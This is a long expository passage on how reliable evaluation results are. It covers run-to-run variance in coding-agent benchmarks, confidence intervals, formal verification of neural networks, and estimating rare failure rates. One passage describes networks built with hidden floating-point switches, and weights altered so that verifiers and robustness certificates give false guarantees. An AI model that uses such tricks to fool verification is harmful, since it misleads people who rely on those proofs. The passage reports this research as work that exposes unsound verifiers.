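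Researchers have known about these problems for decades. In 1998 Thomas Dietterich set out which questions a comparison might answer and recommended McNemar's test for methods that are practical to run only once. In 2006 Janez Demšar recommended the Friedman test for comparisons over many datasets. The test ranks the methods on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Peter Henderson and colleagues reported in 2018 that established results in deep reinforcement learning were hard to reproduce. In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues found that researchers in the same field were doing fewer runs because they had moved to benchmarks that needed more computation.

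### The same coding agents, run ten times

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much coding agents' scores change when the model and tasks stay the same. A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that lets the model search files and run commands. In SWE-Bench-Verified, the agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project, and automatic tests determine whether it succeeded.

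One experiment combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, and at 0 the model should always choose the most probable one. Each of the twelve combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. One agent averaged 31.4%, with scores ranging from 28.8% to 32.4%. A team that ran this agent twice and presented the second run as an improved version could report a gain of more than three points without changing anything.

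Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation, and one agent still scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. Computers round numbers during calculations, and the rounding can depend on how the hardware divides the work and which requests it processes together. A tiny difference can change which token is most probable, and every later token depends on that choice. On one task, two runs at temperature 0 had identical reasoning for 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Temperature 0 can also alter the ability researchers want to measure. It reduced one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

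Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Nine runs on 500 tasks is 4,500 attempts, fewer than the 8,500 in the earlier calculation because repeated runs only establish which agent is better on these 500 tasks. For the agent that averaged 31.4%, the standard deviation between runs is 1.0 point, but the standard error is 2.1 points when the choice of tasks is included. Averaging ten runs would lower that standard error only to about 1.9 points, so learning more about performance on other tasks would mostly require more tasks.

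### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The usual score, pass@1, is the probability of solving a task in a single attempt. Over k attempts, pass@k is the probability that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all succeed.

If an agent succeeds c times in m attempts at a task, researchers estimate these measures by counting the possible groups of k attempts:

- pass@k = 1 − (groups with only failures) / (all groups)
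- pass^k = (groups with only successes) / (all groups)

An agent that succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts at a task has a pass@1 of 60%. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten attempts, of which 6 contain only failures and 15 contain only successes. Pass@2, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds, is therefore 1 − 6/45, or 87%. Pass^2, the chance that both succeed, is 15/45, or 33%. A benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

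| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 with the nano-agent scaffold | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, DeepSWE-preview would solve only about 0.5% of tasks five times in a row. It actually does so on 15.5%, which shows that it solves some tasks fairly consistently and others only occasionally. Pass@5 is useful when somebody can easily recognise a correct answer, for example by running tests, and discard the rest. Pass^5 matters more to someone who relies on the agent to do the same job every day. A team could truthfully say that DeepSWE-preview solves more than half of the tasks, but a user who gets one attempt would see it succeed about a third of the time.

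### Intervals for small benchmarks

The calculations for 500 tasks rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is unsafe for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. Such small benchmarks are increasingly common because difficult specialist tasks are expensive to write.

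The usual 95% confidence interval is the measured score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If an assistant solves 19 of 20 tasks, this gives 85% to 105%, even though a score can't exceed 100%. If it solves all 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty that the assistant never fails.

Less obvious errors also occur in the middle of the scale. Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with known success rates and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 tasks, the supposed 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and even less often on smaller benchmarks. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

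The Wilson interval is one better method. It calculates the standard error that each possible true rate would imply, rather than a single standard error from the measured score as the usual formula does. The interval contains every rate within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the measured score. For 19 successes in 20, it runs from 76% to 99%, and for 20 in 20, from 84% to 100%. For the new assistant's 165 in 500, it differs from the usual interval by only about a tenth of a percentage point at each end.

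Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a prior distribution over the possible success rates and update it with the results. If the prior treats every rate as equally plausible, the interval for a single score is about as good as Wilson's. Bayesian intervals adapt more easily to complicated cases, such as paired comparisons, but they depend partly on the prior. In their simulations, intervals based on a prior that didn't match the true rates still generally did no worse than those from the normal approximation.

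### Tasks that resemble one another

These intervals all assume the tasks are independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about the same text or many bugs from one software project. An assistant that fixes one bug in a project will tend to fix others in it, so each additional bug from that project provides less new information.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of drawing several problems from the same template. The study used GSM-Symbolic, which turns a school mathematics problem into a template and creates many versions by changing details such as the numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten versions each. The ordinary 95% confidence interval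 stayed about the same width, so the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks from each source and ρ measures how similar results from one source are, from 0 (the source makes no difference) to 1 (all its tasks have the same result). Qiu found a ρ of 0.74 for the templates, giving a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7. The standard error grows by a factor of √7.7, or about 2.8, from 3.4 to 9.4 points, close to the 9.2 that Qiu observed.

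Tasks from one software project resemble each other much less. Qiu estimated ρ at about 0.037 for SWE-bench Verified. If the coding-assistant team took 25 tasks from each of 20 projects, the design effect would be 1 + 24 × 0.037, or 1.9. Its 500 tasks would give as much information as about 265 independent ones, and the standard error for one assistant would rise from 2.1 to 2.9 points. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that allow for such groups. These standard errors become unreliable with only a few groups, so Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark.

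The relevant group depends on how far the team wants to generalize. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, each in 100 different wordings. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, they could distinguish all the models. When they treated the subjects as a sample of all the subjects someone might ask about, the ranks overlapped, and three models were candidates for fourth place. The average scores were the same in both analyses, but the second supports a claim about new subjects.

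### Testing many variants

If a team independently tests 20 useless variants of its method at the 5% level, the chance that none of them appears significant is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The chance of at least one false success is therefore 64%.

Choosing the highest score has a similar effect even if nobody calculates a p-value. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best of 20 equally good variants will score about 2.8 points above their true average. The score of the team's assistant could therefore rise from 31% to 33% without any real improvement.

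The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 p-values has to be below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. This keeps the overall chance of a false success at or below 5%, even if the tests are related. But it also raises the number of tasks needed to detect a real two-point gain from about 8,500 to about 16,200 per system. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The team could also pick the best variant and test it once on new tasks, where no correction is necessary.

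Either correction works only if the team counts every comparison it made, including the ones it leaves out of the paper. A leaderboard with 30 systems has 435 possible pairs, and if all the systems were equally good, about 22 pairs would appear significantly different at the 5% level.

Williams prefers to avoid significance tests. Two methods are almost never exactly equal, so it is more useful to estimate the probability that one is better by an amount that matters. Suppose the team considers a difference of less than one point unimportant. If it treats all differences as equally plausible beforehand, the paired results give a 71% probability that the new assistant is better by at least a point, a 24% probability that the two are practically equivalent, and a 5% probability that the new one is worse by at least a point. None of these reaches 95%, so the team would call the result undecided.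 The calculation doesn't protect against choosing the luckiest of 20 variants unless the team also uses a prior in which most variants make little difference.

### Do error bars make papers better?

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, which found that only 16% reported any statistics. Recht, a critic of the growing NeurIPS checklist, doubts that requiring more statistics would help. In July 2025 Recht objected that nobody had explained whether or why the rules on error bars improve NeurIPS submissions. The field's major advances came without them. Researchers adopted the Adam optimizer, larger image-recognition networks and the attention mechanism used in language models because they seemed right and worked.

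In a second post that month, Recht (2025) argued that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors. Adding tasks reduces sampling error, which comes from chance in which tasks are selected, but it does not remove a systematic error such as a badly tuned baseline. Recht would replace the statistical rules with stronger expectations that researchers release their code, data and models, so that others can try a method and decide for themselves.

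*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* provides good evidence for the point about systematic errors. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested models on conversations in which they had to call other software. Changing the random seed altered the scores by up to about 3%, but changing the format of the earlier conversation altered them by 6–8%. Adding a few instructions improved one model about as much as further training typically does. Error bars from repeated runs would not reveal either effect.

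In *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* and the discussion below it, Jessica Hullman (2025) defended the attempt to make researchers report uncertainty. Papers that report a method winning a few trials also imply that it is superior and should replace earlier methods, and Hullman asked what, other than better reporting, would restrain such claims. One commenter replied that overgeneralization is itself a systematic error, and that error bars can hide it by making a paper look rigorous. Hullman shared the worry about false rigour but did not think it justified omitting uncertainty.

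In *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman agrees with Recht that the NeurIPS checklist is far too bureaucratic, but he rejects the conclusion that statistics is a set of arbitrary rules, since a committee can give bad advice about a useful subject. Su (2025) argues in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* that language models are statistical by nature, because they learn from data and produce their answers partly at random. Gelman thinks the models would benefit from new statistical ideas but have done well enough to show that they don't need them.

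Recht is right that the benefit of the rules is unproven, since NeurIPS has never compared papers written under them with similar papers written without them. The historical argument is less convincing for small improvements. Thousands of people tried Adam on their own problems and kept using it, which amounts to a very large repeated experiment. A new method with a two-point lead in one run has no such record, and Bjarnason and colleagues show that the lead could easily vanish in the next run. Releasing the assistant's weights would let others check with little computation whether the lead holds up, but they would still have to repeat the training to find out whether the method produced it.

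Statistical methods can also correct some systematic errors. Researchers increasingly use one language model to grade the answers of another. Arawjo describes a case in which a grader with "substantial agreement" with human raters produced a highly significant difference that did not exist. If the grader favours longer answers, for instance, testing more answers makes the false result more significant. Arawjo recommends having people grade a small sample of the answers, using their grades to estimate the grader's bias, and adjusting both the result and its uncertainty.

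### Models that cost too much to train twice

Some researchers cannot follow the advice to repeat training. *SPICE* (2026), on a method for training language models across many computers, reports one seed for each configuration. Its researchers preferred to spend their computing budget on tuning the settings, and they cite other recent studies that made the same choice. This is a reasonable use of a limited budget, because repeating a comparison between a well-tuned method and a badly tuned one would only make a misleading result more precise, but it leaves the effect of the seed unknown.

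One partial solution is to repeat only the most important comparison. The main experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about 1.07 trillion tokens for the three-billion-weight models alone. The researchers trained two additional seeds for the configuration that mattered most to their conclusions. In every task category, the method changed the results in the same direction with all three seeds. That agreement alone is weak evidence for any one category, because a method with no effect would produce three changes in the same direction a quarter of the time. The largest gains also stayed large, which is stronger evidence. A smaller effect, on recalling text word for word, appeared in only two of the three runs, and the researchers did not rely on it.

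Researchers can also measure the noise on smaller models. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports repeatedly training a model with 50 million weights and finding that almost all of the variation in the final loss came from the seed rather than from the limited test data. The seed's effect was up to three times as large with a higher learning rate or smaller batches. A noise estimate from one small model may therefore be wrong for a large model with different settings.

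Researchers can also design an experiment so that every run contributes to several comparisons. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested several changes to small language models by switching them on and off in 16 combinations, each with two seeds. The researchers estimated the effect of each change by comparing the 16 runs that included it with the 16 that didn't, so every estimate used all 32 runs. The differences between seeds, together with extra runs of one combination, gave a standard deviation of 0.0036 in the loss. The standard error for each effect was 0.0013, and after a correction for 15 comparisons, an effect had to exceed 0.0043 to be distinguishable from noise.

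If the coding-assistant team can do only one training run per method, it can still test the two models on more tasks and run each model several times. This could show that the new model is better than the old one on tasks of this kind. The paper should then describe the result as a difference between two models and leave open how much of it comes from the training method.

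## Proofs about a particular trained network

In formal verification, researchers try to prove that a trained network's outputs have a certain property for every input in a stated set, whereas experiments only show how the network behaves on the inputs they tested. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and a specification, which names the set of inputs and the property. It then tries to prove that the property holds for the whole set, or to find a counterexample, an input in the set for which it fails. If the verifier does neither before time runs out, it remains unknown whether the property holds.

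Researchers often verify local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to a photograph and to every version of it in which no colour value changes by more than a small amount ε. If ε is 1/255, each value may move up or down by one step on the 0–255 scale used in ordinary digital images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so it has up to 3³⁰⁷² such versions. That number has nearly 1,500 digits, so it is impossible to test every version individually.

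### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

ReLU, a function that many networks apply at each neuron, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The specification is that the output never exceeds 3.

The true maximum is 2. If both sums in brackets are positive, the output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, the output equals that sum, which is also at most 2.

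A verifier can use interval arithmetic instead, which tracks only the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and the output lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is correct but too loose to prove the specification. The two ReLUs can't both reach 2, because one requires x₂ to be 1 and the other requires it to be −1, but interval arithmetic doesn't track this dependence.

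Splitting the inputs at x₂ = 0 recovers part of it:

| Part | Range of x₁ + x₂ | Range of x₁ − x₂ | Upper limit on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ from −1 to 0 | −2 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| x₂ from 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | −2 to 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The output is at most 3 in both parts, which proves the specification. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier computes a limit for each part, sets aside the parts where the limit is low enough to prove the specification, and splits the rest again. A stricter specification takes more splitting. Four equal slices of x₂ give a limit of 2.5 and eight give 2.25, so a verifier that keeps halving the slices needs 32 of them to prove that the output is at most 2.1. If the specification were that the output never exceeds 1.5, the verifier could refute it with the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where the output is 2.

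Tighter limits reduce the number of splits needed. Interval arithmetic is the simplest form of bound propagation, which carries limits through the network layer by layer. Stronger forms use linear formulas as limits instead of plain numbers. For any s between −2 and 2, ReLU(s) is at most s/2 + 1. Applying this to both ReLUs gives an upper limit of (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. The x₂ terms cancel, leaving x₁ + 2. Since x₁ is at most 1, this gives the limit of 3 without any split.

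With 3,072 inputs, cutting each range in half once would produce 2³⁰⁷² parts. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split on the neurons, treating "this ReLU's input is positive" and "it is negative" as separate cases. The example has two ReLUs and so four cases, which together give the exact maximum of 2. A network with 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good limits let a verifier rule out most cases in large groups, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast on all of them.

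### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every property that is true. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses these definitions to classify existing methods. Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound but incomplete, since it could not prove the limit of 3. A program that searches for counterexamples and reports the property as true whenever it finds none is complete but unsound, because it accepts every true property but also any false one whose counterexamples are too hard to find.

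Anyone who relies on a proof needs the verifier to be sound. An incomplete verifier only leaves more questions unanswered, and in practice a complete one also leaves some unanswered because it can take too long to run.

### What verifiers proved in the 2026 competition

Developers compare their verifiers each year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranked 13 tools, up from seven in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for an incorrect result.

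| Tool (final place) | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect result or missing counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (1) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 208 |
| Vibecheck (2) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 265 |
| PyRAT (3) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 694 |
| NeuralSAT (4) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 642 |

The winner, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, settled 94% of the problems. "No answer" includes timeouts, crashes and "unknown" verdicts, which the published totals do not separate. On a set of 60 problems chosen partly for their difficulty, the winner settled only 38 of the 60.

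The 13 tools produced 1,135 incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Agate produced 955 of them, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. Seven other tools produced the remaining 180. These figures overstate the number of false proofs, because a tool also lost points if it correctly reported that a property failed but supplied an invalid counterexample.

The competition can also miss false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On one set of 200 problems, the tenth-placed tool, ACT, received credit for proving all 200 properties, while the winner proved 123. The designers of that set had already removed most images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten incorrect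 results on other sets, so its perfect score is weak evidence that all 200 properties hold.

Some problem sets come with known answers. One consists of logic puzzles translated into networks, so the organisers know in advance which properties hold. Another contains counterexamples placed where standard searches are unlikely to find them, and the winner's only incorrect result came from this set. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean does for theorems. Readers would then not have to trust the verifier's code. This would be especially useful for tools such as Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

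### Large networks and narrow properties

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winner proved all 18 properties for this network, within time limits that averaged 20 minutes. Each property concerns small changes to one photograph. Some allow a single pixel to change, and the broadest allows changes to all 150,528 values in the image. A proof for one photograph doesn't cover other photographs, or the same scene in rain.

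Vision transformers use the same basic architecture as language models. One problem set in the competition tested two of them, with two and three layers and about 70,000 weights each. Its designers kept the networks small because transformers are hard to verify. They classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The 200 properties allowed each colour value to change by only one step in 255, but the winner could not settle 77 of them. The designers had left out the easiest cases, so the unsettled share would be lower on a random sample.

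Researchers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this makes the network less accurate. In the set of 60 difficult problems, one network trained to withstand changes of two steps was right on 83.5% of test images, and the winning verifier could prove robustness for 66.0%. A network with the same design, trained to withstand eight steps, was right on 57.2%, and the verifier could prove robustness for 35.5%.

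LLaMA2-70B, a language model released in 2023, has about 500 times as many weights as VGG-16 and about a million times as many as the small transformers. Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says the main exact and bound-based methods still work only for small networks, but predicts that they will eventually be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of weights.

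The number of possible inputs is a separate obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of just 20 tokens. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a verifier that can only run the model and look at its outputs may have to try every sequence up to the chosen length. To avoid trying them all, it needs a set of inputs with a structure it can exploit, such as all requests that fit a fixed template. This kind of proof is therefore far from being able to show that a coding assistant never deletes files outside the project folder, whatever the request.

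### Guarantees that scale further

One way to avoid case-by-case analysis is to calculate a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how quickly a network's outputs can change as its input changes. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a score of 7 and the runner-up, "dog", a score of 4, and the gap between them can shrink by at most 5 for each unit of change in the image. Then no change smaller than 3/5 = 0.6 can alter the label. The check takes milliseconds, and researchers have applied it to models with a billion weights. Because the constant must hold for all inputs, it is often much too cautious for a particular one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that training transformers to have a small constant makes them less able to attend selectively to parts of the input, and still gives guarantees for only tiny changes.

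Randomised smoothing works with a network of any size because it only requires running the network. A smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the network gives the leading label to noisy copies with probability p, above one half, the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within a distance of

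σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. Distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes to the colour values, which range from 0 to 1.

Researchers don't know p exactly, so they estimate it by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels all 1,000 noisy copies "cat". Then p is at least 0.993, with 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, so the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the guarantee holds even if every colour value changes by nearly three steps out of 255. With 10,000 copies, all labelled "cat", the distance would rise only to about 0.80.

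The formula is a theorem, but p is estimated from a sample, so this procedure can issue a false guarantee up to once in a thousand times. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, not the network itself, and the smoothed classifier has to run the network many times for each image. Researchers have adapted smoothing to text, where the noise can be randomly hidden words. *CertMoE* (2026) applies smoothing to language models that send each token through only some of their components.

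### The program that runs may differ from the network in the proof

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers use rounded ones, called floating-point numbers. In the common single-precision format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterwards gives 0. Double precision gives 1, as does single precision if the subtraction comes first. The order can depend on the hardware, which is one reason the coding agents' scores varied even at temperature 0.

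Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but contain hidden switches that change their behaviour under a particular precision or order of operations. These networks could mislead every verifier the team tested, including those that are sound for the exact network. A proof about the real-number model therefore need not hold for the program that users run.

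Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined how much this matters when nobody has tampered with the network. A search on three image classifiers found false guarantees only for changes of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, far too small to matter. At the usual sizes of 0.14 to 0.3, it found none for real test images.

The result was different when Murray altered the weights as an attacker might. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the altered network added a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and cancelled the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in floating point the huge numbers cause large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of the 9,549 guarantees for test images were false. In a similarly altered classifier of small colour photographs, at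 least 7.9% of the guarantees were false.

Murray then built a checker that calculates how far rounding could move the outputs and requires the gap between the top two scores to be larger by that amount. It rejected every guarantee that the searches had refuted, and on most of the networks it rejected few of the others. The theory has a machine-checked proof in Rocq, a system similar to Lean, but the checker is an ordinary Python program that nobody has verified. It also handles only simple networks, not transformers.

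Ordinary programming mistakes can do more damage than rounding. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes how researchers formally verified a Lipschitz-based checker and, while doing so, found exploitable flaws in an earlier one. In one demonstration, the flawed checker certified a network as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although attacks succeeded on an even larger share. A common shortcut can also give false guarantees because it approaches the Lipschitz constant from below. If the true constant in the cat example is 5 and the program stops at 2.5, it will guarantee a distance of 1.2 instead of 0.6.

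Verifiers usually analyse an exported copy of a network, which may differ from the version users run, so the proof may not apply to that version. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses this by defining networks in Lean, so that the assumptions connecting the proof to the running program are explicit.

### Nobody has a formal definition of "helpful" or "safe"

Even a perfect verifier needs an exact property to prove. *Science of Safe AI*, the report of a 2025 workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, found no single concise definition of safety. Participants' examples ranged from "a quadrotor does not hit the ceiling", which a programmer can write as a limit on height, to "bad things do not happen". They agreed that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but may be dangerous in the home of someone who needs assistance.

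One VNN-COMP problem set replaces a question about meaning with one that a verifier can handle. The aim is to recognise certain sentences, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is a robot, however the user words them. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing those lists. The specification requires a small classifier to give the right answer everywhere in the box. The winning verifier proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box or the language model that converts the sentences, and a counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces.

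Language models could help by translating ordinary requirements into formal ones, but they have often changed the meaning. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents built on language models in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. They rate the certainty of most of their main findings as very low because each rests on one or two studies. Newer models may well do better.

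A specification that is correct for single actions may also fail for a whole task. In one study in the review, a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general framework for such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In this framework, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model doesn't have to describe everything, but it should cover every effect relevant to the specification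 and make conservative assumptions where it is uncertain.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list specific threats and deal with them directly. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known about such practical limits for decades, and that people should be "extremely skeptical" of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to objections of this kind, and its readers were divided. One called it "risible" to claim that researchers will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. Another considered much of the plan premature but thought AI could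 help make ordinary software more secure.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that the proof cannot validate its own world model, but moving the problem to the world model can still be worthwhile if that makes it easier. Engineers have good equations for how an aircraft moves, for example, while nobody can write down how a chatbot's advice will affect all its users. Proofs can also cover the ordinary software around a learned system. It is much easier to prove things about a conventional program that blocks the coding assistant's access to files outside the project folder than about the assistant's billions of weights.

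### Where proofs about networks help

Verification works best on small controllers, which have few inputs and precisely defined tasks. ACAS Xu, a long-standing test case, consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and advises one of them how to turn to avoid a collision. Researchers originally needed seconds to days to check one property, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. Unlike the proofs about single photographs, these proofs cover whole ranges of flight situations. Engineers can use the counterexamples to find where a network gives the wrong advice.

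A proof about one decision can also support a guarantee about a long series of decisions. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network with about 9,000 weights to set doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its level in the blood gets too high. The network sets a dose every 12 hours based on the patient's current drug level, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

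The verifier proved that the current level plus the highest rise from the next dose never exceeds the safe limit. If the limit is 20 units and the patient is at 14, for example, the next dose may raise the level by at most 6. The team then used Rocq to prove that if every dose meets this condition, and each peaks before the next is given, the level stays within the limit however many doses follow. The verifier alone could not have handled an unlimited series of doses, and the Rocq proof did not require analysing the network.

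The guarantee depends on a world model that represents the body as a single container, which the drug enters and leaves at fixed rates. It also assumes that patients swallow the drug, but doctors normally give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. Sirman and colleagues presented the controller as a case study and did not evaluate how well it treats patients. The specification doesn't require the controller to treat them at all, so a network that always gave a negligible dose could also be proved to meet it.

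## Estimating how often a system fails

Verifiers can't yet handle the networks behind coding assistants and chatbots, so researchers estimate failure rates by running these systems on many cases and counting the failures. Estimating a very low failure rate can take far more cases than comparing two methods. About 8,500 tasks per system are usually enough to detect a rise from 31% to 33%, because both assistants produce thousands of successes and failures. But 8,500 requests are too few to show that an assistant deletes a user's files in fewer than one request in a million. The test would almost certainly show no deletions if the true rate were one in a million, and it would still have a 92% chance of showing none if the rate were ten times higher.

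### The rule of three

If a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When (1 − p)ⁿ is 0.05 or less, a clean record would be a surprise, so n clean tests rule out that value of p at 95% confidence. The highest failure rate that they leave open is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

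| Clean tests | Highest failure rate they leave open | Failures at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 a day |
| 3 million | One in a million | 1 a day |
| 3 billion | One in a billion | 1 every three years |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but the tests alone don't show whether it is. If one of the tests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. A system has to fail much less often than its target rate to have a good chance of passing every test. Showing that a system meets a target of one failure in 1,000 uses takes 3,000 tests without a failure, and a system that fails once in 2,000 uses would pass all of them only 22% of the time.

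### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss a common requirement that civil aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They consider the requirement reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

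In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test for such a rate. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

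Fixing bugs doesn't shorten the testing time enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over the first few repairs. By extrapolating this trend, they estimated that 23 bugs would have to be fixed before the program met the aircraft standard, and that the last would take 340,000 years to appear. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

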